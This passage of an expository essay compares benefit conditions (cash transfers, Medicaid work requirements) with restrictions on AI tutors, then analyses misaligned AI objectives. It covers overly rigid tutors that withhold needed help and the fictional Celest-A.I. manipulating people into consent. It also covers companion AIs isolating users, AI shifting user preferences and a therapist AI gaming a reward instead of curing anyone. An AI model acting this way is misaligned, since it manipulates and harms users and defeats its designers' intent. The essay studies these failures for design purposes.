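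This is surprising, because the condition was easy to meet. Enrolled children missed only about one day a month on average. Benhassine and colleagues suggest that children who seemed unlikely to meet the condition may not have re-enrolled, even though they would have met it. Headmasters may have made some of these decisions, since few parents knew the rule. At the end of the second year, only about 15% of parents in the conditional districts thought payments depended on attendance, compared with about 12% in the labelled districts.

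That confusion limits what the trial can show about conditions. It compared a label with a label plus a rule that most parents didn't know about, and a rule they understood might have done better. In a Brazilian programme that Benhassine and colleagues cite, attendance rose after families received a formal warning and rose further once they began to lose money. The effect of the warning suggests that reminders could help, though a reminder with no penalty behind it might do less.

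The label seems to have worked partly by changing parents' opinions. Parents in all versions of the programme came to think more highly of education and of the local school, although the programme had changed neither. They apparently took the government's interest as a sign that schooling was worthwhile. A label is less likely to work this way if people already know how valuable the activity is, or don't trust whoever recommends it.

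Other evidence is mixed. A study of Slovenia's child benefit found no sign that the benefit's label affected spending. In Colombia, researchers estimated that children would have had 86% fewer preventive health visits without a condition requiring them. In Mexico, where some families were mistakenly paid without having to meet the condition, the condition made no difference to primary school attendance but helped children move on to secondary school. A condition seems to add most at the point where many people would otherwise stop doing what it requires.

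Labelling is also cheap. The working-paper version of the Moroccan study (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2013, same title) put the cost of an extra year of education at about $89 in payments and $10 in administration. The government later expanded Tayssir to as many as 800,000 children a year, according to The African Mirror's *Moroccan schools are fuller thanks to cash grants*, which describes the expanded programme as conditional.

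### Work requirements and lost paperwork

In Malawi, programme staff checked the school registers themselves. Many programmes instead require recipients to prove that they have complied, so people can comply and still lose their benefits. The share who fail, *f*, then includes people who lost a letter or couldn't use a website.

Arkansas began enforcing a work requirement for Medicaid in June 2018. Adults aged 30 to 49 who were not exempt had to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, and at first they could report only online. After three months of non-compliance, they lost their insurance for the rest of the year. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

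Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states for the New England Journal of Medicine. The share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, but employment did not rise measurably. More than 95% of the people subject to the policy already seemed to meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption, so the policy could change very few people's behaviour. If *m* is close to zero, the condition does harm no matter how valuable work is.

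In July 2023 Georgia opened a Medicaid programme for poor adults who could document, before enrolling, 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. A year later fewer than 5,000 people had enrolled, far below the state's projections. The US Government Accountability Office later found that administration had cost about twice as much as medical care. The people who enrolled did gain insurance, so the programme looks better compared with no expansion of Medicaid than with an expansion without a work requirement.

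Tests of need can exclude people in the same way. Benhassine and colleagues cite research from Indonesia, where one programme required poor households to register in person on a particular day. Only 61% of the very poorest did so. Another test there, which estimated poverty from household characteristics, wrongly excluded 53% of poor households.

#### The national requirement

A 2025 federal law extends Medicaid work requirements to much of the United States from 1 January 2027 at the latest. *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027* (Paluzzi, 2026) describes terms that resemble those in Arkansas. Some adults aged 19 to 64 must show that they spend 80 hours a month in work, community service or a work programme, study half-time, or have an income of about $580 a month. Pregnant women, medically frail people and parents of children aged 13 or younger are among those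 exempt.

The government has since allowed states a six-month grace period, which Landi (2026) describes in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*. Through 30 June 2027, states that choose it can test their systems without removing otherwise eligible people for non-compliance. Salcedo (2026) reports in *Medicaid's work rule is due January 1* that the requirement should apply to about 20 million adults, but that a court ruling and states' requests for further delay have made the timetable uncertain. As of early December 2026, it is too soon to know how many people will lose coverage nationally.

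A few states started early, and Salcedo describes a disputed case from Nebraska that KFF Health News first reported. A 64-year-old man with kidney cancer learned from a hospital that he no longer had Medicaid. He says a call-centre worker told him he had to work to keep it, and he cancelled a scan. But the number he remembers calling belonged to a contractor that handled food-stamp accounts, and the state health department has no record of the call. It would be hard to decide whether to count him as harmed by the work requirement.

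### Conditions on an AI's help

Making help conditional on behaviour is harder to justify when the help comes from an AI than when it is cash, unless the AI controls something scarce. A charity can give a withheld payment to someone else, but an AI saves almost nothing by withholding an explanation, so the user's loss rarely benefits anyone else.

Suppose a company's coding assistant won't fix a bug for new engineers until they have tried to fix it themselves. Some would have tried anyway. The rule helps those who try because of it and learn something, but others will give up or paste in a few meaningless lines to pass the check. As with the schoolgirls' reports of their own enrolment, a count of attempts could make the rule look effective when it isn't. A better measure is whether engineers can fix a similar bug a month later without help. Designers face the same problem with AI tutors that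 require an attempt before giving help.

An AI that requires proof of need is more likely to repeat what happened in Arkansas. For example, an assistant that helps people apply for benefits might ask for three recent payslips before it will start. Someone paid in cash may have no payslips, yet be the kind of person the service is for. The designer should have staff review a sample of refusals by hand to find out how many of those people qualified. If many did, the assistant could look up existing records with the person's permission, or accept their word when a mistake would do little harm.

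Requiring users to accept advice is also dangerous because the advice may be wrong. A debt assistant might negotiate with creditors only for clients who follow its budget. A client who rejects the budget because it leaves out money for a sick parent would have to choose between a bad plan and no help. As with the girls who left school in Malawi, the people who fail the condition may be the ones most harmed by losing the help.

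Designers can easily overlook these people because they disappear from the records. Suppose 100 people ask the debt assistant for help, 70 accept its budget and 63 of those are satisfied. A survey of those 70 would show 90% satisfaction, but only 63% of the people who asked got help that satisfied them. Both the evaluation and the AI's objective should include everyone who asked. An objective that counts only the people who accept the budget gives no weight to what happens to the other 30.

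Before imposing a condition, a designer could randomly assign users to three versions of the AI: one that helps on request, one that also explains why trying first is worthwhile, and one that requires an attempt. If the explanation works as well as the requirement, as the label did in Morocco, there is no reason to turn anyone away. The designer should also ask users what they think the rule is, since a requirement that people misunderstand can discourage them without changing what they do. If the requirement proves worthwhile, the penalty for failing it should be small and reversible. A girl in Malawi who missed too much school lost one month's payment, while people in Arkansas could lose their insurance for the rest of the year.

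## AI tutors that may not give the answer

AI tutors are the best-tested AI systems that are restricted in how they may help people. Their aim is for students to learn, and they may help only with hints or questions. Giving a student the answer raises their score on the current exercise, but they may learn less than if they had worked it out themselves. Unlike a work requirement, this rule excludes nobody, but it can prevent the tutor from helping students who need something other than a hint.

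In most cases the rule is an action restriction, meaning that the designer forbids the tutor to write out the solution but keeps learning as the goal. Researchers need to test students later without AI to find out whether this helps, because a score on the exercise itself includes whatever the AI contributed.

### Hints and answers in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 prompted to give hints but never the full solution.

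| How students practised | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 with hints only | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint version more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same as with no AI. Allowing for sampling error, its effect on exam scores, compared with using books and notes, could have been anywhere from about a 9% drop to a 7% gain. The trial is good evidence that the hint version avoided the harm seen with ordinary GPT-4, but it doesn't show that students learned more from hints than from a textbook.

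The rule against giving solutions may not be the only reason the hint version worked better. That version also had the teachers' correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, while ordinary GPT-4 had neither. Ordinary GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when simply asked for the answer. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues argue that copying harmed learning more than these errors did. GPT-4's faulty reasoning lowered students' scores on the practice problems but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Students with ordinary GPT-4 also most often just asked for the answer.

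Students who had used ordinary GPT-4 didn't realize they had learned less, and those who had used the hint version wrongly thought it had improved their exam results. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been misleading about both groups.

### Harm from correct answers

Later experiments show that an AI can reduce what people learn even when its answers are right. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people, using GPT-5 supplied with the correct solutions. In the larger of two trials on fractions, 585 adults worked through 11 problems with or without the AI, then three more with no help. People who had been given the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. The AI group also skipped slightly more of these problems, though that difference could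 easily be chance. An earlier trial found larger gaps, but its method of excluding people probably left the AI group with weaker participants.

In the AI group, the 61% who said afterwards that they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

That result is weaker evidence for a hints-only rule than it looks, because people chose how to use the AI. Another 12% said they hadn't used it at all, and they solved 89%. The group without AI had practised in much the same way but solved 77%, so the people who chose not to use it were probably more able or more determined to begin with. A warm-up test had found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy questions. Greater ability or determination may also explain some of the advantage of the people who asked for hints.

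### Students who learned more with an ordinary chatbot

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more when they could use an unrestricted chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly selected which students could use AI, which nearly always meant ChatGPT. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. On an unannounced test a week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though the evidence for this gap is weaker (p = 0.068).

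Some students in the AI group cheated on the first test. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody cheated on the test a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is more trustworthy.

The researchers read the chat logs to see how students had used the AI. About 61% of AI users had worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had let it do the work for them, and 27% had done both. A week later, the students who had worked with it scored 0.24 standard deviations above the group without AI. Those who had let it do the work scored 0.24 below, but there were probably only about seven of them, so that figure is very uncertain.

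A rule against writing students' essays would still have allowed explanations, the most useful kind of help, but a rule that the AI may only ask questions would have prohibited them.

Contractor and Reyes also summarise other experiments in which researchers restricted an AI or steered how students used it. The results vary a lot.

| Restriction or guidance | Students in the trial | Effect on a test without AI, compared with freer use (standard deviations) |
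|---|---|---|
| Hints only, maths in Turkey | 839 | 0.18 higher |
| A set sequence of prompts, construction engineering | 95 | 0.78 higher |
| A tutor that guides instead of solving, programming in Munich | 275 | No clear difference |
| Written advice on using ChatGPT to learn, Esperanto in Nottingham | 572 | No improvement |
| AI available only after ten minutes of reading, economics in Berlin | 334 | 0.21 lower |

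In Berlin, students who could use the AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone first scored 0.13 higher, which was not statistically significant. Making students try on their own first is a common and plausible design, but here it seems to have reduced the benefit.

### Why the results differ

The task probably matters most. In a fractions exercise, the answer is all the student has to produce, so an AI that supplies it leaves the student nothing to practise. A student trying to understand gene editing still has plenty to do after an AI has explained how an enzyme cuts DNA.

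Time limits affect what students do with the effort AI saves them. Most of the undergraduates used their full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI, but those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The adults doing fractions received a flat fee and could finish as fast as they liked. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI mostly harmed those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as everyone else scored the same as students without AI.

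The rewards also differed. The undergraduates earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, which gave them a reason to learn the material, while the adults earned nothing extra for getting fractions right.

Model quality matters less than it might seem. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than the GPT-4 used in the Turkish trial, so students who copy from them are more likely to copy a right answer. But Liu and colleagues found lower scores even when the AI's answers were correct, and students are more tempted to copy from a reliable AI.

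The value of a restriction depends on what students would use without it. In Turkey, students with the hint version scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher than students with ordinary GPT-4, and no higher than students with books and notes. The comparison with books is the relevant one for a school deciding whether to allow AI in a supervised classroom. The comparison with ordinary GPT-4 fits homework better, because many students would otherwise use an unrestricted chatbot. But the trial may overstate how well hints protect students at home, because classroom staff stopped them from opening other websites.

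### From a prompt to a limit on each reply

The easiest way to enforce a hints-only rule is to put it in the prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) notes that this often fails because students can get round the rule by rewording a request or asking more directly. A model can also follow the rule too rigidly.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, September 2026) compared how three AI tutors responded to 150 moments when real chemistry students were stuck. A model told only to act as a tutor gave a direct answer 51% of the time. When the instructions added that it should guide the student instead of giving the answer, it asked a question every time and never offered even a partial answer. A third tutor, with detailed teaching instructions, mixed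 questions, hints, corrections and encouragement. It ran on an older model than the other two, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference, but a designer who only bans answers still has to decide what the tutor should do instead.

Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a tutor for two university programming courses that makes this decision afresh at each turn. Help comes in eight levels. The lowest is encouragement. Higher levels include pointing to a concept, asking a leading question, describing an approach in words and giving code with gaps. The highest is the full solution, which only an instructor can unlock. Each reply then goes through several steps:

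1. Ordinary program code sets the highest level of help allowed on this turn. It uses records of what the student has mastered and never reads the student's wording, so a student can't argue the limit upwards.
2. The model writes a reply, with the limit included in its instructions.
3. A fixed check removes any solution code that it recognises.
4. If the turn looks risky, another model compares the reply with the limit and can send it back for rewriting.

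Students who have mastered less are allowed more help. If a student shows the tutor faulty code and asks for help, the tutor is normally allowed to describe the approach in words. The limit on help can be lower during an exam or when the student is restricted for bad conduct.

Pisan tested whether the system withheld too much as well as too little. Scripted "students" demanded the code, claimed that a teaching assistant had approved it, or were honestly stuck. The tutor passed the test, which required it to stay within its limit on at least 95% of turns under pressure. With the honestly stuck students, the checking model could send back no more than 5% of replies and block none outright. No real students took part, so the test shows that the limit can be enforced, but not whether it helps anyone learn.

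### Students who stay stuck

Withholding an answer holds students back most when hints have stopped working. Ahtisham and colleagues also analysed 1,260 real sessions with the chemistry tutor, which had instructions never to solve the problem. They counted a student as stuck after a wrong, vague or hesitant answer or a request for help, and as unstuck when the student's next message was completely correct. Students got unstuck on the next turn about 40% of the time at first, 26% of the time after three stuck turns in a row, and 19% of the time after six or more.

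The tutor's questions were useful early on but later lost most of their value. The table shows how much the chance of getting unstuck differed, in percentage points, when the tutor's reply included each kind of help.

| Kind of help | First stuck turn | Fourth stuck turn |
|---|---|---|
| A question from the tutor's script | +20 | +3 |
| A follow-up question | +15 | +3 |
| Addressing the student's error | +5 | +12 |

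After a scripted question had failed, students got unstuck 28% of the time when the tutor asked another one and 40% of the time when it addressed the error. Direct answers did slightly worse than other replies at every stage, so the results don't support giving the solution. They suggest that a tutor should become more specific the longer a student stays stuck. The chemistry tutor had already been instructed to do this, but it sometimes kept asking questions.

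One session in five ended before the student reached any calculations. In those sessions, students spent most of their time working out which concepts applied. After a turn spent planning a strategy, they went back to concepts 60% of the time, compared with 18% for students who reached the calculations. The tutor chose the topic of each exchange, so it was partly responsible for these students repeatedly returning to concepts.

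The study didn't randomise the tutor's replies to real students, so those still stuck after four turns may have deeper problems than those stuck for one. A correct next message also doesn't show lasting learning. But experienced teachers saw a similar problem. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in UK schools. An AI drafted questions to help students find their own mistakes, and human tutors checked every message before it went out. The tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, and 44% of those changes (roughly one message in nine overall) adjusted the pace so that students wouldn't get exasperated.

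Some of those students were not stuck. One tutor described the AI asking a child to dig deeper into a correct answer when the child understood it and wanted to move on. A rule that keeps some students from copying wastes the time of those who already understand.

Students tutored by an AI under the supervision of human tutors, who corrected it, got the first question on the next topic right 66% of the time, compared with 61% after a session with a human tutor alone and 56% after a pre-written hint. The advantage over pre-written hints is clear, but the advantage over human tutors is uncertain. Tutors that give only hints can therefore differ greatly in quality. Because human tutors corrected the AI, the trial can't show how well it would do alone.

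### Leaving for another chatbot

A student who dislikes a restricted tutor can open an unrestricted one, much as someone given food aid can resell it, except that the student doesn't need a buyer. A university teacher who built a question-asking tutor for a class of about 15 describes this problem in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026). The tutor was excellent for students willing to engage with it but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an ordinary chatbot was "two browser tabs away". The teacher's solution was to end the course with a one-to-one conversation in which students have to explain their own work, which gives them a reason to understand it whichever AI they used.

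In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) measured how many students left. They randomly assigned students in a beginners' Python course to one of four tutors and included 132 of them in the analysis. None of the tutors would write a complete solution. Two gave short, direct explanations, and two only asked questions. One tutor of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other had only the chat.

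| Tutor | Helped me finish the tasks (out of 5) | Messages per problem | Students who fully explained a bug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, sees the work | 4.27 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Explains, sees only the chat | 4.16 | 4.7 | 61% |
| Only asks questions, sees the work | 3.53 | 5.1 | 48% |
| Only asks questions, sees only the chat | 4.12 | 11.1 | 50% |

Students rated the question-only tutor that could see their work significantly less helpful than the others. Seven of its 30 users (23%) turned to another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. The differences in use of other chatbots and in understanding were not statistically significant, but with groups of about 30, the study could have detected only large differences.

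Oddly, letting the tutor see students' work made the question-only version less popular, perhaps because a question is more irritating from a tutor that can plainly see the bug. When the tutor saw only the chat, students at least had a reason to explain themselves, although they had to send about twice as many messages.

Most of the 20 students who used another chatbot said that their tutor had given inadequate guidance, and a few complained of going in circles. These complaints are reasons to improve the tutor. If a student left because the tutor wouldn't do the homework, that would be evidence that the rule withheld help the student wanted, but it wouldn't show that the rule was bad.

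A student's decision to leave a restricted tutor is harder to interpret than a refugee's decision to resell food aid. A refugee who sells rice at a loss gives up some of its value, whereas a student gives up almost nothing by opening another tab, so even a mild preference is enough to make them leave. That preference may also be a poor guide to what the student will learn, as it was in Turkey. And while a family that sells its lentils recovers some of the value it lost to the restriction, a student who switches to an unrestricted chatbot loses whatever protection the restriction gave. That loss may be substantial. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, links generative AI to less time spent on maths problems and less knowledge gained from them.

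A stricter tutor can protect students less overall if more of them leave it. Suppose that students who stay with a strict tutor do 0.18 standard deviations better than they would with an unrestricted chatbot, as in Turkey, but 30% of students switch to the chatbot. The average benefit is then 0.7 × 0.18, or 0.126. A looser tutor that explains more might help those who stay by only 0.15 but lose just 10% of students, for an average benefit of 0.135. Apart from the 0.18, these numbers are invented. The calculation also assumes that the students who leave are typical, but those most tempted to copy may be both the most likely to leave and the most harmed by leaving.

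### A "See Solution" button

Some designers let students turn off the restriction within the tutor itself. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tutor in a large university programming course. For one week's lab, 885 students worked on three short tasks with a tutor that would explain ideas but not write code. A "See Solution" button switched the restriction off, and students were told that they were welcome to use it.

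Half of the students used the option to see the solution at least once, and 14% used it on all three tasks. The other half completed the lab without it, so many students will accept a restriction that they are free to drop. Some of those who never used it said that seeing the solution would spoil the learning or feel like cheating, and others said the restricted tutor had been enough.

Students who used the button on every task averaged 66% in the course's supervised exams, compared with 72% to 73% for everyone else. Weaker students would have been stuck more often, so the gap doesn't show that the button harmed them. But it suggests that an optional restriction gives the least protection to the students who may need the practice most.

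One rule would suit some of these students much better than others, because they pressed the button for different reasons. Many were stuck, and some of them then worked backwards from the solution to understand it. Others had already finished and wanted to check their work or compare methods. A hints-only rule would have taken useful help away from these students while protecting them from little. But some were short of time or admitted to being lazy, and one asked the course not to "give us the option to be lazy". For that student, a firm rule would be weak paternalism, since it would serve an aim the student already had.

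The 50% figure may not apply elsewhere. The restricted tutor didn't receive the problem description, which probably frustrated students, and the instructions for one task told them to ask it for code it would refuse to give. The three tasks were also worth only 0.1% of the course grade, so students had little reason to care how they finished them.

The teacher can see when students use the button, which is a clear advantage over a rule that they get round in another tab. But Kapoor and colleagues didn't test what students learned or count how many also used outside chatbots. A course could do both by giving the button to a random half of its students, asking everyone what else they had used, and testing them all a few weeks later without AI.

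## What a more capable AI does with the same objective

The AI tutors in these trials could do little about students who opened another chatbot. A more capable AI might be able to make the other chatbot less attractive, or change what the students wanted, and a fixed-means objective could give it a reason to do so.

Iceman's story *Friendship is Optimal*, which appeared in late 2012, shows what such an AI eventually does. According to the plot summary on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the toy company Hasbro hires a studio to make an online game based on its cartoon My Little Pony. The studio's head, Hanna, a leading AI expert, builds an AI to run the game. The AI looks like the cartoon's Princess Celestia, and its one goal is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies".

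The AI, called Celest-A.I., invents a way to move a human mind into the game permanently, which destroys the person's body. It needs people's consent and may not coerce them, but nearly everyone eventually agrees. They live as ponies in worlds the AI designs around what each of them enjoys. The human species dies out, and the AI begins turning the Earth, and later whole galaxies, into computers to run the game.

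The story is convenient for explaining a mechanism because most of the plot is the AI finding new ways to do well on its objective, but it is not evidence about real AI systems.

### What the AI can change

A fixed-means objective counts only *W_c*, the gain that comes through the channel. Across many people, the AI's score is roughly:

*score = n × g*

Here *n* is the number of people using the channel and *g* is their average gain from it. Each person's gain depends on how good the help is, what they want and what else they have. A free-means objective is to increase *n × g + D*, where *D* is the total change in people's welfare outside the channel. An AI under an action restriction also tries to increase this sum, but is not allowed to take some actions.

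A hints-only tutor can improve its hints but can change almost nothing else. As an AI becomes more capable, it can influence more of what determines *n* and *g*.

### Better help and more users

Improving the help raises *g*. The designer wanted this, and all three kinds of objective reward it. Celest-A.I. does it often. Ponies are vegetarian, for example, so it provides plants that taste of meat for people who would miss meat. But improvements inside a channel tend to run out, and the loss compared with a free choice grows with the amount of help, as it did for the household that received 10,000 units of food.

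Recruiting people raises *n*. An AI with a free-means objective or an action restriction has no reason to recruit someone who is just as well off elsewhere. But under a fixed-means objective, the AI gains from every new user who benefits from the channel, even if they gave up something better to use it. In the story, Celest-A.I. recruits a lonely student called David by dwelling on his failures at dating.

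### Changing what people want

The AI can also raise *g* by changing people so that they want what the channel offers. Lars, an employee of the games studio, has a miserable first month as a pony. He then learns that the AI could have altered him to enjoy it, and asks why it didn't arrange for him to want the alteration. He realises that it has just done so and asks for the alteration, which the AI makes.

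Free-means objectives also have this problem if they measure welfare by people's satisfaction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with her fast food. The objective specifies no channel, and banning some other action, such as ordering the food without asking, wouldn't remove the incentive to soothe her.

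An AI that can choose how to help people gains by shifting their preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. If its objective fixes how it must help, it gains instead by shifting their preferences towards that kind of help. A companion AI, for example, would gain from users who prefer its company to other people's.

### Making life outside worse

People usually benefit more from one source of help when they have less help from elsewhere. Suppose a company builds a companion AI to make people less lonely, and counts only the benefit they get from chatting with it. The numbers for one user here are invented.

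| What the AI does | Gain through chat | Change elsewhere | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats and leaves the user's friendships alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Helps the user join a choir | 1 | +3 | 4 |
| Discourages the user from seeing friends | 5 | −6 | −1 |

An AI with a free-means objective helps the user join the choir, while one with a fixed-means objective isolates the user, because that objective doesn't count the six points lost elsewhere. A worse life outside can also raise *n* by giving more people a reason to join.

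If the company keeps its fixed-means objective and bans the AI from discouraging friendships, the AI leaves them alone. It still won't mention the choir, because doing so would lower its score from 2 to 1. It would also gain from any way of keeping the user at home that the ban doesn't cover, such as being especially entertaining on choir nights. An action restriction works better when added to a free-means objective, because the AI then has no reason to look for such gaps.

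The damage need not be deliberate. In the story, people with essential but unsatisfying jobs leave for the game, so life gets worse for everyone who stays. Lars has made a fortune from the game but finds less and less to spend it on. A choir that loses half its singers to companion AIs might also close. A free-means objective counts this loss but would still allow it if those who left gained more than the others lost.

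### Consent as a target

Requiring the AI to get people's consent may not protect them from all this. The requirement is an action restriction, since it forbids the AI to proceed without consent. But only people who consent add to *n*, so the AI gains by getting them to consent.

Celest-A.I. has to follow only the exact wording of its rules, which doesn't require that people understand what they agree to. Lars gets drunk on a single virtual beer before he agrees, and the story hints that the AI gave him far more alcohol than one beer contains. The AI may not coerce people, but it may arrange events so that they choose to upload. When Lars objects that this amounts to coercion, the AI replies that its programmed definition of coercion doesn't cover such arrangements.

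An AI can also keep asking until someone agrees. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of agreeing each time, the AI asks once a week, and agreement is permanent. After three years, the chance that they have agreed is 1 − 0.98^156, or about 96%. The AI doesn't have to become more persuasive, because it can ask again after each refusal and needs the person to agree only once. The calculation assumes that each week's answer is independent of the last, which would not be true of someone with a settled objection.

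An AI free to choose how it helps would also have a reason to seek consent under the same rule, but only where it expected the person to be better off. An AI whose objective fixes how it helps gains from consent even if refusing would be better for the person.

Designers could require informed consent and forbid manipulation, but they would have to define manipulation. The definition should rule out getting someone drunk but allow telling them a relevant fact. It is harder to say what an AI may do when it knows which true facts will persuade a particular person and what mood will make them receptive. A rule that lets people change their minds later is easier to write, but it would not help anyone whose body no longer exists.

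### When an incomplete goal does harm

The companion example depends on the numbers chosen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about goals that leave out something people value. In their model, a person is better off with more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's goal includes only some of these attributes.

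One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and total welfare is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Wellbeing is the hardest to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the goal. If none of the amounts can fall below zero, the system might go through these stages, with starting values chosen for illustration.

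| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | AI's score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the AI makes people better off by raising revenue, which was too low. Later it raises revenue further by taking resources from diversity and wellbeing, where they were worth more. Its score on the objective rises throughout, so designers who watched only the score would see no sign of trouble.

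Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI's optimisation eventually settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. That value may be tolerable, but their main theorem gives conditions under which the result is a disaster. Suppose that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of welfare, the AI will push welfare below it if at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough. This holds for every incomplete goal of this kind, so choosing the included attributes more carefully doesn't help.

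A fixed-means objective is an incomplete goal in this sense, because it leaves out everything people get outside the channel. But the theorem also assumes that the channel competes with those other things for resources. The hints-only tutor competes for little besides the student's time, while Celest-A.I. competes for all the matter in the universe. The theorem also assumes that the AI keeps optimising the same goal until it can do no better. Few real systems do that, because developers stop training or change the goal.

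Two remedies follow from the model. The first is to require the AI to leave the omitted attributes as it found them, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. The companion AI would then not be allowed to affect the user's friendships at all, which would rule out the choir as well as the isolation. This requirement is also hard to enforce when nobody can list everything that matters. The second remedy is for people to keep revising the goal as conditions change. This is guaranteed to help only if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Otherwise, the AI could do great damage for a tiny gain before the first revision.

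### A little credit for the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an objective can fail badly even if it keeps the real goal and adds only a small bonus for using the preferred means. One of the paper's hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first and then for longer and longer. The short exercise is unpleasant and useful only as a step towards a cure.

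Their mathematical model fits a simplified version of the case, with numbers invented for illustration:

1. On any day when the therapist has no patient, there is a 1% chance that one arrives.
2. The patient's exercise costs them 1 in discomfort, and the therapist can complete the cure the next day, which is worth 100. The patient then leaves.
3. Curing every patient produces an average benefit of about 0.97 a day, because most days are spent waiting.
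4. The designer scores each day of exercises as +5 instead of −1, to encourage good practice.
5. Curing patients now scores about 1.03 a day on average, while repeating the exercise with the same patient scores 5. The AI never cures anyone, and the patient loses 1 a day.

With these numbers, any score above about 1 for the exercise has the same effect, even though the cure scores 100. The result depends on two conditions: the AI can reach the real goal only rarely, and it can repeat the means any number of times. Many kinds of help meet both conditions, since a person who has recovered, learned the subject or found a job no longer needs the service.

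A designer can also create this problem by adding a bonus unintentionally. Developers often train AI systems by having people choose between examples of behaviour and inferring from their choices what they value. People often choose a step because of where it leads, but the usual methods can treat the step itself as valuable. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which an AI learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge this way. The AI had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the learned reward gave credit for being near the goal, so it stayed at the top rung.

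### Whose preferences should count

The model of omitted attributes assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's preferences can change, the AI can influence them, and the same action may be good by one set of preferences and bad by another.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he rates each later one at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. If it planned only one round ahead, it wouldn't show him any conspiracy theories.

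Bob's original preferences favour never showing him this material, and his later preferences favour always showing it. No course of action is best by both, so somebody has to decide which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The AI converts him because his later ratings outweigh the first |
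| Bob's at the end | The AI converts him even if it has only one round |
| Bob's at the start | If he already believes in conspiracies, the AI keeps him that way |
| Bob's as he would have developed without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping him improve on that |
| Every possible Bob's | The AI may have to do nothing |

Relying on someone's original preferences can also make them unhappy. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Each of the eight approaches either leads to some influence that seems wrong or makes the AI too cautious to be much use.

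Carroll and colleagues also prove that the incentive to convert people like Bob extends beyond their numerical example. They consider a simple world with two possible sets of preferences, where one AI action permanently switches a person from the first to the second. If the person would give higher average ratings after the switch than the AI could ever get without it, an AI that maximises ratings and plans far enough ahead will make the switch. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results and that the AI finds the best plan.

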